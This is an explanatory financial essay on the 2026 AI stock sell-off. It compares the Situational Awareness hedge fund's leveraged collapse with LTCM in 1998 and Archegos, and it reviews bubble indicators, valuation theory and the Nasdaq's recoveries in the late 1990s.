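In *Bubbles for Fama* (2017), Greenwood, Shleifer and You took up Fama's challenge by collecting every large boom in an American industry between 1926 and 2014. According to CXO Advisory's *Equity Industry/Sector Price Run-ups and Future Returns* (2024), the study defined a boom as a rise in an industry's shares of more than 100% in two years, both outright and after subtracting the market's return, and of at least 50% over five years. The study also defined a crash as a drawdown of 40% within two years.

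They found 40 booms, of which 21 crashed and 19 did not. The chance of a crash was a little over 50%, compared with 14% in a random two-year period since 1928, according to Advisor Perspectives (2017). Yet average returns after a boom were not unusually low, because the industries that kept rising made up for the ones that crashed. Health care shares, for example, more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then gained over 65% a year for three years, and had no significant drawdown until 1981, according to The Irrelevant Investor, a finance blog. An investor who sold every industry that doubled would have avoided some large losses but would not have earned more on average.

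Four features helped to forecast which booms would crash: how volatile the shares were, how often they changed hands, how many new shares companies issued, and the path of prices, since booms that accelerated late were more likely to crash. On at least two of these measures, chip shares in June 2026 looked more like the booms that crashed, because their prices had risen steeply in the spring and were already swinging violently before the peak.

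July's fall was not a crash by this definition, since SOX fell about 29% from its peak and even the KOSPI fell just under 40%. If chip shares met the conditions for a boom in the spring of 2026, the two years allowed for a crash would run until the spring of 2028.

With only 40 cases, 21 crashes are consistent with a true crash rate anywhere from about 37% to 68%. The uncertainty is wider still because the cases are not independent. Industries tend to boom together, as several did in the late 1990s. Even so, 40 cases are a much better basis for a forecast than one precedent. People who compare 2026 with 2000 have picked one of the 21 crashes, knowing how it ended, while someone more hopeful could pick health care in 1978, which did not crash.

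A similarity to 2000 helps predict a crash only if the shared feature was more common before crashes than before continued gains. Suppose, using invented percentages, that exciting new technology was present in 80% of the booms that crashed and 70% of those that did not. Finding it in 2026 would raise the chance of a crash from 52.5% to only about 56%. If the second percentage were 30% instead, the chance would rise to about 75%. The second percentage can't be estimated from the 2000 crash alone, because that requires data on booms that did not crash.

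The Nasdaq's history shows that shares in a technology can lose three-quarters of their value even if the technology changes the economy, and that a market doesn't have to fall soon after a famous warning. It can't show how likely either outcome is.

Economists at Cambridge and London Business School used language models to score 170 years of articles in *The Economist* for signs of speculation, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*. Their index gave a 97% probability of a bubble in September 2026, compared with 94% before the dot-com crash. They also found that the magazine had warned of far more bubbles than occurred. The September figure came after a summer in which chip shares plunged and journalists wrote widely about bubbles, so it partly measures the same commentary that made the comparisons with 2000. It gives no date for a crash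 and does not support the headline's suggestion that one had begun.

### How a high price can be rational

In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, Pastor and Veronesi answer "Not necessarily." They start from a standard formula in which a share is worth 1/(r − g) times next year's dividend, where r is the return investors require and g is the steady rate at which dividends grow. If r is 10% and g is 5%, the share is worth 20 times next year's dividend.

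Now suppose the company's growth rate is uncertain, with an even chance of 2% or 8%, so the average forecast is still 5%. At 2% growth the share is worth 12.5 times the dividend, and at 8% it is worth 50 times. The average is 31.25 times, so uncertainty alone makes the share 56% more valuable. The good outcome adds more than the bad one takes away, because fast growth compounds while a shareholder can lose only what the share cost.

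The effect is larger when investors accept a low return, and it makes prices more sensitive to a change in that return:

| Expected growth | Value at r = 10% | Value at r = 11% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for certain | 20 | 16.7 | −17% |
| 2% or 8%, equally likely | 31.25 | 22.2 | −29% |

A one-percentage-point rise in the required return reduces the value of the company with the more uncertain forecast far more, even though both companies have the same average forecast. Uncertainty is therefore another reason for AI shares to be sensitive to interest rates.

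The example also shows that a crash does not prove there was a bubble. If growth turns out to be 2%, the share drops from 31.25 to 12.5, a loss of 60%, although the original price was fair. The share would also fall, by 36% to 20, if evidence gradually narrowed the range of forecasts to their average of 5%. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applied this reasoning to AI before the sell-off and predicted that price-earnings ratios would fall as the technology's economic importance became clearer.

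Pastor and Veronesi calculated how much uncertainty would justify the Nasdaq's peak and found the amount high but plausible. The same uncertainty could also explain the large daily swings in its shares, which gives the theory some support beyond the prices it was meant to explain. But the valuation is extremely sensitive to the growth rate assumed in the best case. Raising that rate from 8% to 9% in the example doubles the best-case value from 50 to 100 times the dividend, and nobody in 1999 could have told those two rates apart. A model this flexible can be made to fit almost any price, so its fit with the Nasdaq's peak is weak evidence that the price was right.

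They accepted that some investors had behaved irrationally and argued only that irrationality was not needed to explain the peak (quoted in Finance Professor Blog, 2004).

On 17 August 2026, less than three weeks after the July low, five economists at the European Central Bank drew on this work in *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026). They argued that a correction in share prices is likely whether or not current prices are rational. If investors are overconfident, prices fall when that confidence fades, but even rational prices can fall because the technology succeeds.

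That second path comes from a later paper by Pastor and Veronesi. While a technology is small, its failure would hurt only a few companies, and investors can protect themselves by owning many others. Once the whole economy relies on it, its failure would hurt almost every company, so investors demand a higher return for a risk they can't spread. In the example where growth is known to be 5%, raising the required return from 10% to 12% cuts the value from 20 to about 14 times the dividend. Wider adoption should also raise profits, but if growth rose to 6%, the value would still drop to about 17 times the dividend. Growth would have to reach 7% to keep it at 20.

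Andersson and colleagues were most concerned about how a correction would affect the euro area. Households there held about €440 billion in American technology shares, much of it through index funds, and may not have noticed how concentrated those funds were. A sharp fall could lead them to withdraw money, forcing the funds to sell and pushing prices down further. Governments and central banks also had less room to respond than after 2000.

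The conclusion works better as a warning to prepare than as a forecast. Andersson and colleagues gave no probability, said the timing was unknowable, and allowed that shares might end up much higher than today even after a correction, so their prediction is hard to get wrong. Their precedents, which include railways, radio and the internet, are also technologies that people remember partly because the shares collapsed. The argument does show that someone can reject the word "bubble" and have good reason to fear a large fall.

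### Lamont's changing verdict

Lamont uses a checklist of four signs, which he calls the "Four Horsemen of the Bubble Apocalypse". All four were present in 1999 and 2000. The table gives his assessments at the start and near the end of 2026.

| Sign | What Lamont looks for | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluation | Prices far above historical norms and expert estimates | Plausible | More plausible, but not extreme |
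| Bubble beliefs | Many investors who think prices are too high but will rise further | Present | Present |
| Issuance | Companies selling many new shares and buying back few | Absent | Present, though not strongly |
| Inflows | Many new buyers | Present | Present |

Lamont gives extra weight to overvaluation and issuance because they are easier to measure. Executives know their own companies well, so he treats their decision to issue shares as a sign that the price is too high. In the year to January, American companies bought back more shares than they sold, by an amount equal to 0.9% of the market's value, whereas at the peak in 2000 they had sold a net 5%. "Maybe I should say there's not a bubble yet," he told Fortune (2026).

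He had also said beforehand what would change his mind. In Acadian's *Bubble Watch, Part 4*, he wrote that a huge wave of initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public, in 2026 would be a sign that the bubble had arrived. In his January paper, he expected South Korean small investors to be at the centre of any full-blown American bubble. Their borrowing did a lot of damage in July, but mostly in Seoul.

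By June, Lamont was alarmed but undecided. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm*, reported his concerns on 12 June, ten days before SOX peaked. One was dispersion, or how widely monthly returns vary between shares. It reached 15.0% in April and 15.6% in May, about twice its average since 1995, and had been higher only in December 1999 and February 2000. In May, Micron gained 87.8% and SK Hynix 78.6%. Each made up less than 1% of a global share index at the start of the month, but together they produced 17% of the index's return that month.

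High dispersion fits a bubble, but it also fits the kind of uncertainty that Pastor and Veronesi described. Lamont accepted that AI might have changed what these companies were worth. His records go back only 31 years, so the comparison with the dot-com peak again relies mainly on one precedent.

He was also concerned about profit forecasts. Analysts expected the profits of S&P 500 companies to grow by 20.2% a year over the long term, more than the 18.6% they had expected at the peak in 2000. Since 1985 their forecasts had averaged 13%, while profits had grown by about 7% a year. Over five years, annual growth of 20.2% would raise profits by 150%, while growth of 7% would raise them by 40%. This is a strong reason to distrust low forward price-earnings ratios, because inflated forecasts make shares look cheaper than they are.

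In November Lamont thought there was a 70% chance that the American market was already in an AI bubble. *The smart money is selling equity*, which he wrote for Acadian that month, reports that companies had issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares in a year, or 3.1% of the market's value. That was still below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021. He also thought shares looked more overvalued because long-term interest rates, after inflation, had risen about one percentage point during the year.

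Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* that $2.2 trillion of the $2.4 trillion came from SpaceX's stock market debut in June, which Lamont counts at the company's full market value rather than the sum it raised. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, or about a quarter of 1% of the market. The Magnificent Seven issued a net $276 billion, so all other companies together were still buying back more shares than they sold.

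The size of the change since January is uncertain too. Lamont's January paper implies net buybacks of nearly $600 billion in the year to November 2025, but his November count puts them at $69 billion. A change in data sources may explain the gap. On either figure, companies have moved from buying back shares to selling them, but the shift outside SpaceX is much smaller on the lower one.

Lamont said that one company was "not enough" to make a wave, although in a market dominated by a few giants a wave might consist of a few very large sales. He was unsure whether companies were selling because their shares were overpriced or because they needed money for data centres. If they mainly needed the money, the sales are much weaker evidence that prices were too high.

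Lamont's move from "not yet" to 70% is nevertheless better evidence than most of the commentary that summer, because he had named the missing sign before it appeared. But it is not a forecast of an imminent fall. To become certain, he wanted to see a successful IPO by the AI company Anthropic, followed by hundreds of smaller ones at about five a week. Companies can sell shares on that scale most easily while prices are rising, so he could become certain of a bubble while investors were still making money from it.

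## Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and Situational Awareness in 2026

The comparison with 1998 is about forced selling, which can make prices fall steeply with or without a bubble. In both 1998 and 2026, a celebrated hedge fund lost most of its clients' money on investments it had borrowed money to buy.

### Convergence trades

Long-Term Capital Management, or LTCM, opened in early 1994. Its partners included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1997, and a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. LTCM's main strategy was the convergence trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999). It looked for similar securities whose prices had moved unusually far apart, bought the cheaper one and sold the more expensive one short, which means borrowing and selling it in the hope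 of buying it back for less.

Suppose two nearly identical bonds cost $99 and $100, and a fund buys the cheaper one and shorts the other. If the prices meet, the fund earns $1, whether bonds in general have gone up or down. If the gap widens to $3, the fund loses $2.

A profit of $1 on a $99 bond is small, so LTCM borrowed heavily to make such trades on a huge scale. Investors earned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996, and a little under 20% in 1997, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a group of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators. At the end of 1997 LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors, which reduced its capital to $4.8 billion. It kept its positions as large as before, so its leverage rose.

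On 31 August 1998 LTCM had more than $125 billion of assets, about 54 times its remaining capital of $2.3 billion and about 26 times its capital in January. The GAO, Congress's auditor, put LTCM's ratio of assets to capital at 28 in *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), and compared it with 30 at Merrill Lynch and 34 at Goldman Sachs. Those firms held less volatile assets and had other income to draw on in a bad month.

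LTCM also held derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, with a face value of about $1.4 trillion. Face value greatly exaggerates how much a fund can lose. But each contract had a bank or broker on the other side, which would have had to replace the contract if LTCM had failed.

### The arithmetic of forced selling

Write L for a fund's leverage, and call the fund's own money its equity. If prices fall by a fraction d, then:

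Loss = L × d × starting equity

Sale needed to restore the old leverage = L × d × (L − 1) × starting equity

The sale is larger than the loss because the debt stays the same when prices fall. A fund with $100 of equity and leverage of 4 holds $400 of shares and owes $300. After a 10% fall it holds $360 and still owes $300, so its equity is $60. At leverage of 4, $60 supports only $240 of shares, so the fund has to sell the other $120. The table compares this fund with one that also starts with $100 of equity but has leverage of 25, close to LTCM's at the start of 1998.

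| | Leverage 4, prices fall 10% | Leverage 25, prices fall 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Assets before the fall | $400 | $2,500 |
| Assets after the fall | $360 | $2,475 |
| Equity after the fall | $60 | $75 |
| Sale needed to restore leverage | $120 | $600 |
| Leverage if the fund sells nothing | 6 | 33 |
| Price fall that wipes out the fund | 25% | 4% |

The fund with leverage of 25 has to sell six times its original equity after a fall that most investors would barely notice.

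Those sales can push prices down again. If selling the $120 of shares lowers their price by another 5%, the equity drops from $60 to $48 and the fund has to sell another $36. The rounds of sales get smaller as long as other investors will buy without a large discount. The rounds can get larger if the fund owns too much of what it is selling, or if nervous lenders lower the leverage limit. If lenders cut the limit from 4 to 3 after the first fall, the fund would have to sell $180 instead of $120.

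LTCM was in trouble both because it held more than a tenth of all outstanding contracts in a few futures markets and because its lenders became stricter as its losses grew.

### The collapse and the meeting at the New York Fed

On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world sold risky securities and bought the safest government bonds. LTCM had mostly bet that the price gaps between the two would close, but they widened. It held positions in many countries, but they were all much the same bet. It lost $1.8 billion in August, 44% of the capital it had at the start of the month.

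The GAO found that banks had relied on the partners' reputations instead of examining what the fund owned. Some had not asked for initial margin, the deposit that normally protects a lender against future losses. By 21 September, lenders were trying to value LTCM's positions at what they would fetch in a hurried sale and were demanding collateral to match. The President's Working Group concluded that further losses could have led to a default as early as 23 September.

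That morning a group that included Warren Buffett's company offered to buy the portfolio, but the deal fell through within hours. At a meeting at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, LTCM's main lenders and trading partners then agreed to put about $3.6 billion into the fund for 90% of it. The Congressional Research Service counts 13 firms, while the Working Group and the GAO count 14. The larger number is probably right, because GAO staff collected information from all 14.

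The Fed hosted the talks and encouraged an agreement but provided no money. In *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*, Greenspan (1998) told Congress that the New York Fed had wanted only to make an orderly outcome more likely. William McDonough (1998), the New York Fed's president, testified the same day that abruptly closing LTCM's positions would have posed unacceptable risks to the American economy.

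LTCM's troubles endangered markets more than its lenders. Its 17 largest trading partners might have lost a total of $3 billion to $5 billion, with some losing $300 million to $500 million each. The eight American firms that joined the rescue each had between $4.7 billion and $42.7 billion of capital, so regulators thought they could bear such losses. But if LTCM had defaulted, all its partners would have tried to sell its collateral and replace its contracts at once, when buyers were already scarce. Fed officials feared that some credit and interest-rate markets might briefly stop working.

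Critics replied that saving a fund for the rich from its own mistakes would encourage others to take similar risks. Greenspan defended the decision by pointing to the state of the markets. He said LTCM's troubles would hardly have attracted notice 18 months earlier.

### Situational Awareness loses two-thirds of its value

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay predicting rapid progress in AI and enormous demand for computing power. That September he founded a hedge fund of the same name. It bought shares in companies that supply chips, data centres and electricity, and shorted software companies that he expected AI to harm.

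Goldman Sachs lent to Situational Awareness from the start, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citigroup followed, according to Zhao's *“AI股神”崩盘记*, a Chinese article based on the *Wall Street Journal*'s reconstruction of events. At the end of June, Sandisk and Micron made up more than 56% of the fund's disclosed American shareholdings.

Situational Awareness gained 439% in the first half of 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Aschenbrenner’s $24B AI Hedge Fund Unwinds Trades After Losses*, which draws on reports by the *Financial Times* and CNBC. In July its main holdings fell while the software shares it had bet against rose. On 24 July Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that AI shares were at their most attractive prices since early 2025, and the fund looked for more capital. Within days it was selling shares to meet margin calls.

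By the afternoon of Wednesday 29 July the fund was offering its stake in Anthropic, worth about $5 billion, at a 10% discount and with a 12-hour deadline. Anthropic had to approve any transfer, so the fund approached only investors who already owned Anthropic shares. One of them, David Mann, concluded that only someone desperate would be selling. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) puts the amount on offer at $3.5 billion, which may have been only part of the stake.

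Situational Awareness was also negotiating with two larger hedge funds, Citadel and Millennium. Citadel's founder, Ken Griffin, and his colleagues stayed up all night examining the portfolio, according to Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen of Reuters. The parties finished signing at about 9:10 on Thursday morning, 20 minutes before the New York market opened, at more than 10% below market prices. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026) report in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* that Citadel bought only the part of the portfolio that the fund had financed with borrowed money. In several less precise accounts, Citadel bought every listed share the fund owned. Situational Awareness repaid its lenders and kept its Anthropic stake.

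Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had lost 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year, Sen and Saini (2026) reported. These figures are consistent, given rounding, because a gain of 439% turns $100 into $539, and a 67% loss reduces that to $178, a gain of 78%. The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter and was up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. It must have gained about 5% over August and September, before AI shares fell again in October.

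Few clients can have earned that 88.5% on all their money, because the fund managed only about $1.5 billion in the summer of 2025. Someone who invested at the start of July had about a third of their money left at the end of the month and needed a gain of roughly 200% to break even.

### How large the fund was, and how much it had borrowed

Published figures for the fund's size in 2026 range from $9 billion to $45 billion, because the fund grew very quickly and the figures measure different things.

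| Figure | When | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $9.28 billion | Filing available in April | All assets, before subtracting debts |
| $13.68 billion | End of March | American-listed shares and options only |
| $24 billion | Reported on 30 July | The fund's size, with no date given |
| More than $45 billion | Early July | Investors' capital at the peak |
| $16 billion | Late July | Listed shares around the time of the sale |
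| $10–15 billion | After the sale | What remained |

The lowest figure comes from a regulatory form that *Situational Awareness LP* (2026) summarises. The March figure is misleading in a different way, because the filing values an option at the price of all the shares it covers, though the option itself costs much less. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) shows that $8.46 billion of that figure consisted of put options, which gain value when a share falls. *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) is one source for the $24 billion figure, which may have been out of date after the spring's gains.

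The $45 billion is plausible as investors' capital. To reach it with a 439% gain and no new deposits, the fund would have needed about $8.3 billion in January, which is close to the amount in the April filing. A 67% loss on $45 billion is also about $30 billion, the July loss that Zhao reports. That loss would leave $15 billion, so unless clients withdrew money, the upper end of the range for what remained fits better than the $10 billion in Roytburg's article.

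The reports on borrowing are harder to reconcile. Roytburg writes that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for each dollar of capital, which is leverage of 4 to 5 because leverage also counts the investor's own dollar. Hedgeweek's *When leverage becomes systemic* puts the fund's leverage at close to 400%, or 4.

Leverage of 4 on $45 billion would mean $180 billion of positions. Judging by the size of its Sandisk and Micron stakes, the fund disclosed only about $20 billion of American holdings at the end of June. It also owned shares in South Korea and in private companies, but these are unlikely to make up the difference. A fund with leverage of 4 would also lose all its capital if its positions fell by 25% and it sold nothing. By 30 July, Situational Awareness's largest holdings in the spring, Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave, had each fallen by more than 35% in the month.

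Estimating leverage from the loss gives a lower number. If the fund's shares fell 35% on average, a loss of 67% implies leverage of about 1.9 if it held its positions until the end, or 2.6 if it sold steadily to keep leverage constant. Losses on the software bets and the discount to Citadel would make the true figure lower still. The estimates may be consistent with Zhao's statement that leverage reached 400% because he said it did so only at times, or the 400% figure may describe only the part of the portfolio that banks had financed.

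### How far the likeness to LTCM goes

Craig Pirrong, a finance professor at the University of Houston, saw the same story in both funds. In *A Story as Old as Time*, Pirrong (2026) describes a supposed genius who has a winning streak, borrows more, and then has to sell into a falling market while rivals who can see the trouble sell first. Rajat Baijal, a part-time lecturer at Columbia University, made a similar comparison in *The Situational Awareness Collapse*, written for the university's risk management programme. The article carries a note that it does not represent the university's view. The technology writer Tae Kim (2026) put Situational Awareness in a line of failures that began with LTCM and included Amaranth, which collapsed in 2006, and Archegos, which collapsed in 2021.

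Pirrong and Baijal's argument about the hedges is sound. LTCM's partners believed losses in one country would rarely coincide with losses in another. Aschenbrenner's short positions in software companies would have protected the fund if all technology shares had fallen together. But, as Baijal points out, buying chipmakers and betting against software were both bets on enthusiasm for AI. When that enthusiasm faded, chip shares fell, software shares rose, and the fund lost on both.

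The two funds were hedging different things, however. The issuers of two similar bonds must pay what they owe at maturity, so the gap between the bonds' prices has to close eventually if neither issuer defaults. The firms that took over LTCM could wait for that, and they got their money back with a modest profit. Sandisk's price does not have to rise, nor Adobe's to fall. Waiting would have helped an owner of Aschenbrenner's portfolio only if his forecast about AI came true and share prices did not already reflect it.

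Both funds were also too large for some of the markets they traded in. LTCM had already found in August that it couldn't reduce its positions without moving prices against itself. Shares in Nebius, Bloom Energy, Sandisk and Core Scientific, which Situational Awareness owned, fell by between 9% and 24% from 24 to 28 July, as traders guessed that the fund would have to sell.

But one fund's selling explains little of the wider fall. Its disclosed American holdings of about $20 billion were about 1% of the $2.2 trillion that the companies in SOX lost in July. Even if every dollar of selling removed five dollars of market value, that would account for less than 5% of the loss. The dates are stronger evidence, because SOX had already fallen 18.2% for the month by 17 July, while Zhao dates the sales to meet margin calls to the week of 27 July. The fund may have reduced its positions earlier, and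 other investors had copied its trades, so its effect could have been larger than these figures imply. They suggest that forced selling by Situational Awareness deepened the last few days of a decline that had other causes.

Lenders faced much less danger in 2026. LTCM's trading partners faced losses on contracts that were hard to value or replace, while the banks that lent to Situational Awareness held listed shares as collateral and recovered their loans. Chris Kotowski, an analyst at the investment bank Oppenheimer, told Hedgeweek that the Anthropic stake had probably saved the fund from following LTCM and Archegos, whose troubles spread to banks.

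The damage did reach one large investor, the trading firm Jane Street, which had a stake in the fund. It lost about $15 billion in July, its first monthly loss in roughly a decade. Zhao attributes most of this to the fund, but *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month in a decade* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) attributes only part of it to the stake and part to bad bets in Asian markets. Jane Street then also took less risk in other strategies. Many firms did the same after their losses in August 1998, which is why buyers were so scarce by that September. Jane Street was in a far better position to recover than those firms, since it had already earned more than $40 billion of trading revenue in 2026 and could still sell $14.6 billion of bonds in August.

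Unlike in 1998, no central bank or regulator had to organise a solution for Situational Awareness. This was partly luck, because markets outside AI were calm. Greenspan's remark about LTCM implies that the same fund can be harmless in one year and dangerous in another.

The difference is also partly due to what the funds owned. A buyer can value listed shares from public prices and take delivery of them quickly. LTCM had tens of thousands of trades, many of them private contracts with dozens of banks. The failed offer on 23 September shows that a private purchase of LTCM was conceivable, but it would have been much harder to complete overnight.

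LTCM lost less money than Situational Awareness but was the greater threat because of its debts and its contracts with others. LTCM lost almost 90% of its capital, or a little over $4 billion, between January and September 1998. Situational Awareness lost about seven times as much in a month, and more than three times as much after adjusting for inflation.

### The accusation against Citadel

After the sale, some of Aschenbrenner's admirers claimed that Griffin had engineered the fund's collapse to buy its shares cheaply. They pointed to a note from before the Federal Reserve meeting that ended on 29 July, in which Citadel had predicted that the Fed would raise interest rates.

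Pirrong rejected the claim because the fund was already in serious trouble and the Fed left rates unchanged, contrary to the prediction. He instead blamed the Fed's decision for the final blow, but the timing makes that doubtful too. The Fed announced its decision on Wednesday afternoon, when Situational Awareness was already looking for a buyer. A Citadel executive had contacted the fund by that morning, or on Tuesday according to Zhao.

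Citadel gained from the deal, or at least had the opportunity to. It bought at a discount hours before AI shares rose, and its main fund gained 6% in July. But profiting from the purchase is not evidence that Citadel caused the seller's distress. Citadel has bought from struggling funds before, including Amaranth in 2006 and Sowood in 2007, and the lenders wanted a buyer who could pay at once.

A milder version of the accusation concerns short sellers in general. Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run, in which weakness causes more weakness, and complained about trading in shares associated with his fund. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that rivals had worked out what he owned and bet against it. Their clues included the fund's public filings and the daily reports in which prime brokers, the banks that lend to hedge funds and hold their securities, summarise their clients' trading.

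S3 Partners, a firm that tracks short selling, found no evidence of a widespread attack by short sellers, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness losses driven by crowded AI trades, not short-seller attack*. The number of shares sold short had risen during the year by 122% at T1 Energy and 98% at Iren, but had fallen by 10% at Sandisk, one of the fund's two largest holdings. CoreWeave and Core Scientific had issued convertible bonds, which can be exchanged for shares. S3 estimated that 30% to 40% of the short positions in those companies belonged to bondholders who were protecting themselves against a fall in the share price rather than betting on one.

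This is good evidence against a large campaign that lasted for months. It is weaker evidence about the last week of July, because a trader could have profited from the fund's distress by buying put options or selling shares they already owned, and S3's count would include neither. People who sensed a forced seller probably did sell opportunistically, but that falls far short of a plot.

*SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) reported on 24 August that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had demanded information from banks about the fund's trading. Such an inquiry doesn't imply that anyone broke the law, and the report doesn't mention any suspicion that Citadel caused the collapse.

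### Archegos, a closer precedent

On the day of the sale, Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* (2026) described it as a sequel to Archegos, which managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune and collapsed in March 2021. Archegos resembles Situational Awareness more closely than LTCM does. Hwang used money from several banks to bet that a handful of shares would rise, and when some of them fell, he could not meet the margin calls. The rest of the stock market was barely affected.

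Archegos's banks faced a prisoner's dilemma. If they all sold slowly, they would get better prices and share a small loss. But whichever bank sold first would get the best price, and the others would have to sell after prices had dropped. So each had a reason to break an agreement to wait, and to fear that the others would. Pirrong recounts that the banks discussed an orderly sale, Morgan Stanley sold $5 billion of shares, and the others then rushed to follow. Together the banks lost more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse.

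In 2026 Citadel bought the borrowed part of the portfolio, so no bank had to worry about another bank selling first. The lenders may also have acted faster because they remembered the collapse of Archegos in 2021. Ghose (2026), in *Citadel pounces*, suggests that the collapse probably made Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and JPMorgan more cautious, and adds that only a few firms had the knowledge and finance to buy so large a portfolio overnight.

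Lenders could see less of the risk at Archegos than at Situational Awareness. Archegos mostly used swaps, contracts under which a bank holds the shares and passes on the gains and losses, so its name did not appear in public filings and no bank knew the full size of its bets. Situational Awareness published many of its American holdings every quarter, which gave both lenders and rivals a better view of the risk.

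Archegos is a less comforting precedent than LTCM for someone who bought AI shares at the July low. ViacomCBS, one of Archegos's largest holdings, closed at $100 on 22 March 2021 and at $48 four days later. At the end of the year, long after the banks had finished selling, it was at about $30. Archegos's buying had helped push the price up, so the price before the crash was a poor guide to what the shares were worth. Situational Awareness's buying may also have pushed up the share prices of smaller AI companies during the spring.

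The shares in Aschenbrenner's portfolio rose on 30 July. *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* (Sosnick, 2026) attributes the relief to the removal of a forced seller, which immediately improved the balance between supply and demand. That is a sound reason for prices to recover roughly what they had lost to the forced selling. But its effect can't be separated cleanly from that of Microsoft's results, which had come out the evening before and gave investors a reason to buy AI shares even if no fund had been in trouble.

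The shares had not left the market either, because Citadel did not intend to keep them. By 21 August it had told its investors that it had cut the risk from the purchase by more than 80%, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel offloads 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio*. Its large block trades came to just over $4 billion, a quarter of the $16 billion portfolio, so it must have cut the rest of the risk through smaller sales or hedging. Citadel could choose when to sell, which harms prices much less than selling to meet a margin call, but other investors still had to buy the shares.

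Even in 1998, the Nasdaq Composite fell for another two weeks after the rescue, reaching its low on 8 October, between the first and second of the Fed's three interest-rate cuts. Citadel's purchase of part of Sowood's portfolio in the summer of 2007 solved Sowood's immediate problem but not the trouble in mortgage lending behind it. The S&P 500 reached a new record that October and then lost more than half its value.

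## The Nasdaq's recoveries before 2000 and the role of interest rates

The Nasdaq Composite recovered all its 1998 losses by December of that year, then more than doubled before its peak in March 2000. It had also recovered from three smaller falls since 1996. Anyone who thought the July 2026 sell-off was a pause could therefore point to several falls during the internet boom that had been good times to buy.

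Liu Gang and Hao Yuening, analysts at the Chinese investment bank CICC, made this argument in detail on 27 July, two days before the low, in *中金：科网泡沫破裂前跌过几次？* ("How many times did the market fall before the dot-com bubble burst?"). They warned that simply matching the present to a past date is mechanical and perhaps useless, and looked instead at why each fall had started and ended.

### Four falls and four recoveries

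| Dates | Fall in the Nasdaq Composite | Price-earnings ratio | What set it off | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May to 29 July 1996 | 14.6% | 26.2 to 23.0 | Falling memory prices, rising bond yields, a rush of internet IPOs | Strong results from companies that did not make memory |
| 22 January to 21 April 1997 | 13.3% | 27.4 to 23.7 | A price war in network cards | Strong results elsewhere in technology |
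| 9 October 1997 to 11 January 1998 | 13.9% | 31.3 to 26.0 | The Asian financial crisis | International loans to Asia, results better than feared |
| 20 July to 9 October 1998 | 25.9% | 33.7 to about 25 | Weak sales in Asia, Russia's default, LTCM's losses | LTCM's rescue and cuts in interest rates |

Each fall began when the price-earnings ratio was close to its highest in three years, and a drop in that ratio accounts for nearly all of the loss. The profits of the companies in the index shrank by 2.7% during the first fall and grew slightly during the other three.

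The 1996 fall in technology shares most closely resembles that of 2026 because it involved memory chips. American chipmakers were expanding their capacity by about 70% a year, and the price of DRAM, the standard computer memory, dropped 62% between January and June. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, the US government's ten-year borrowing rate, had also risen from 5.6% to 6.8%. Shares began to recover in late July, when leading technology companies that did not make memory reported profits 46% higher than a year earlier.

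Memory makers faced a glut in 1996, but in July 2026 their contract prices were still rising. The Nasdaq therefore recovered from worse news than investors had in 2026. That is little reassurance to Micron or SK Hynix shareholders, because DRAM prices kept falling after the index began to recover and dropped 84% over 1996 as a whole.

The fall in early 1997 was similar. Intel cut the price of some of its network cards, which connect computers to each other, by 40%, and the market leader, 3Com, warned that this would hurt its profits. Cisco's customers could not switch suppliers as easily, and its profits held up. Liu and Hao found that profit growth at five leading technology companies rose from 38% to 60%. Investors concluded that the trouble was limited to the makers of standard parts, and the Nasdaq recovered while 3Com's profits shrank.

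The third fall had a cause outside the industry. Share prices in Hong Kong fell nearly 30% in October 1997, and analysts cut their forecast for American technology companies' profit growth from 21% to 10%. Intel, Microsoft and Cisco then did better than investors had feared, and by 23 February 1998 the Nasdaq was at a record, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nasdaq Closes at High as Dow Edges Lower*.

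Only the fourth fall involved a shortage of credit in the United States. In mid-August 1998, companies with weak credit ratings paid about 4.0 percentage points more than the government to borrow, and by mid-October they paid 6.8 points more. The recovery from this fall is also the only one of the four that Liu and Hao attribute to interest rate cuts.

### Checking the falls against the index

CICC's figures for the second and third falls match the Nasdaq's closing prices, although the date given as 11 January 1998, a Sunday, should be the Friday before. The other two falls were larger than the table shows. In 1996 the index fell about 17% from its peak on 5 June to its low on 24 July. In 1998 it fell 29.5%, from 2,014 on 20 July to 1,419 on 8 October. Liu and Hao end that fall one day later, after the index had risen 5%.

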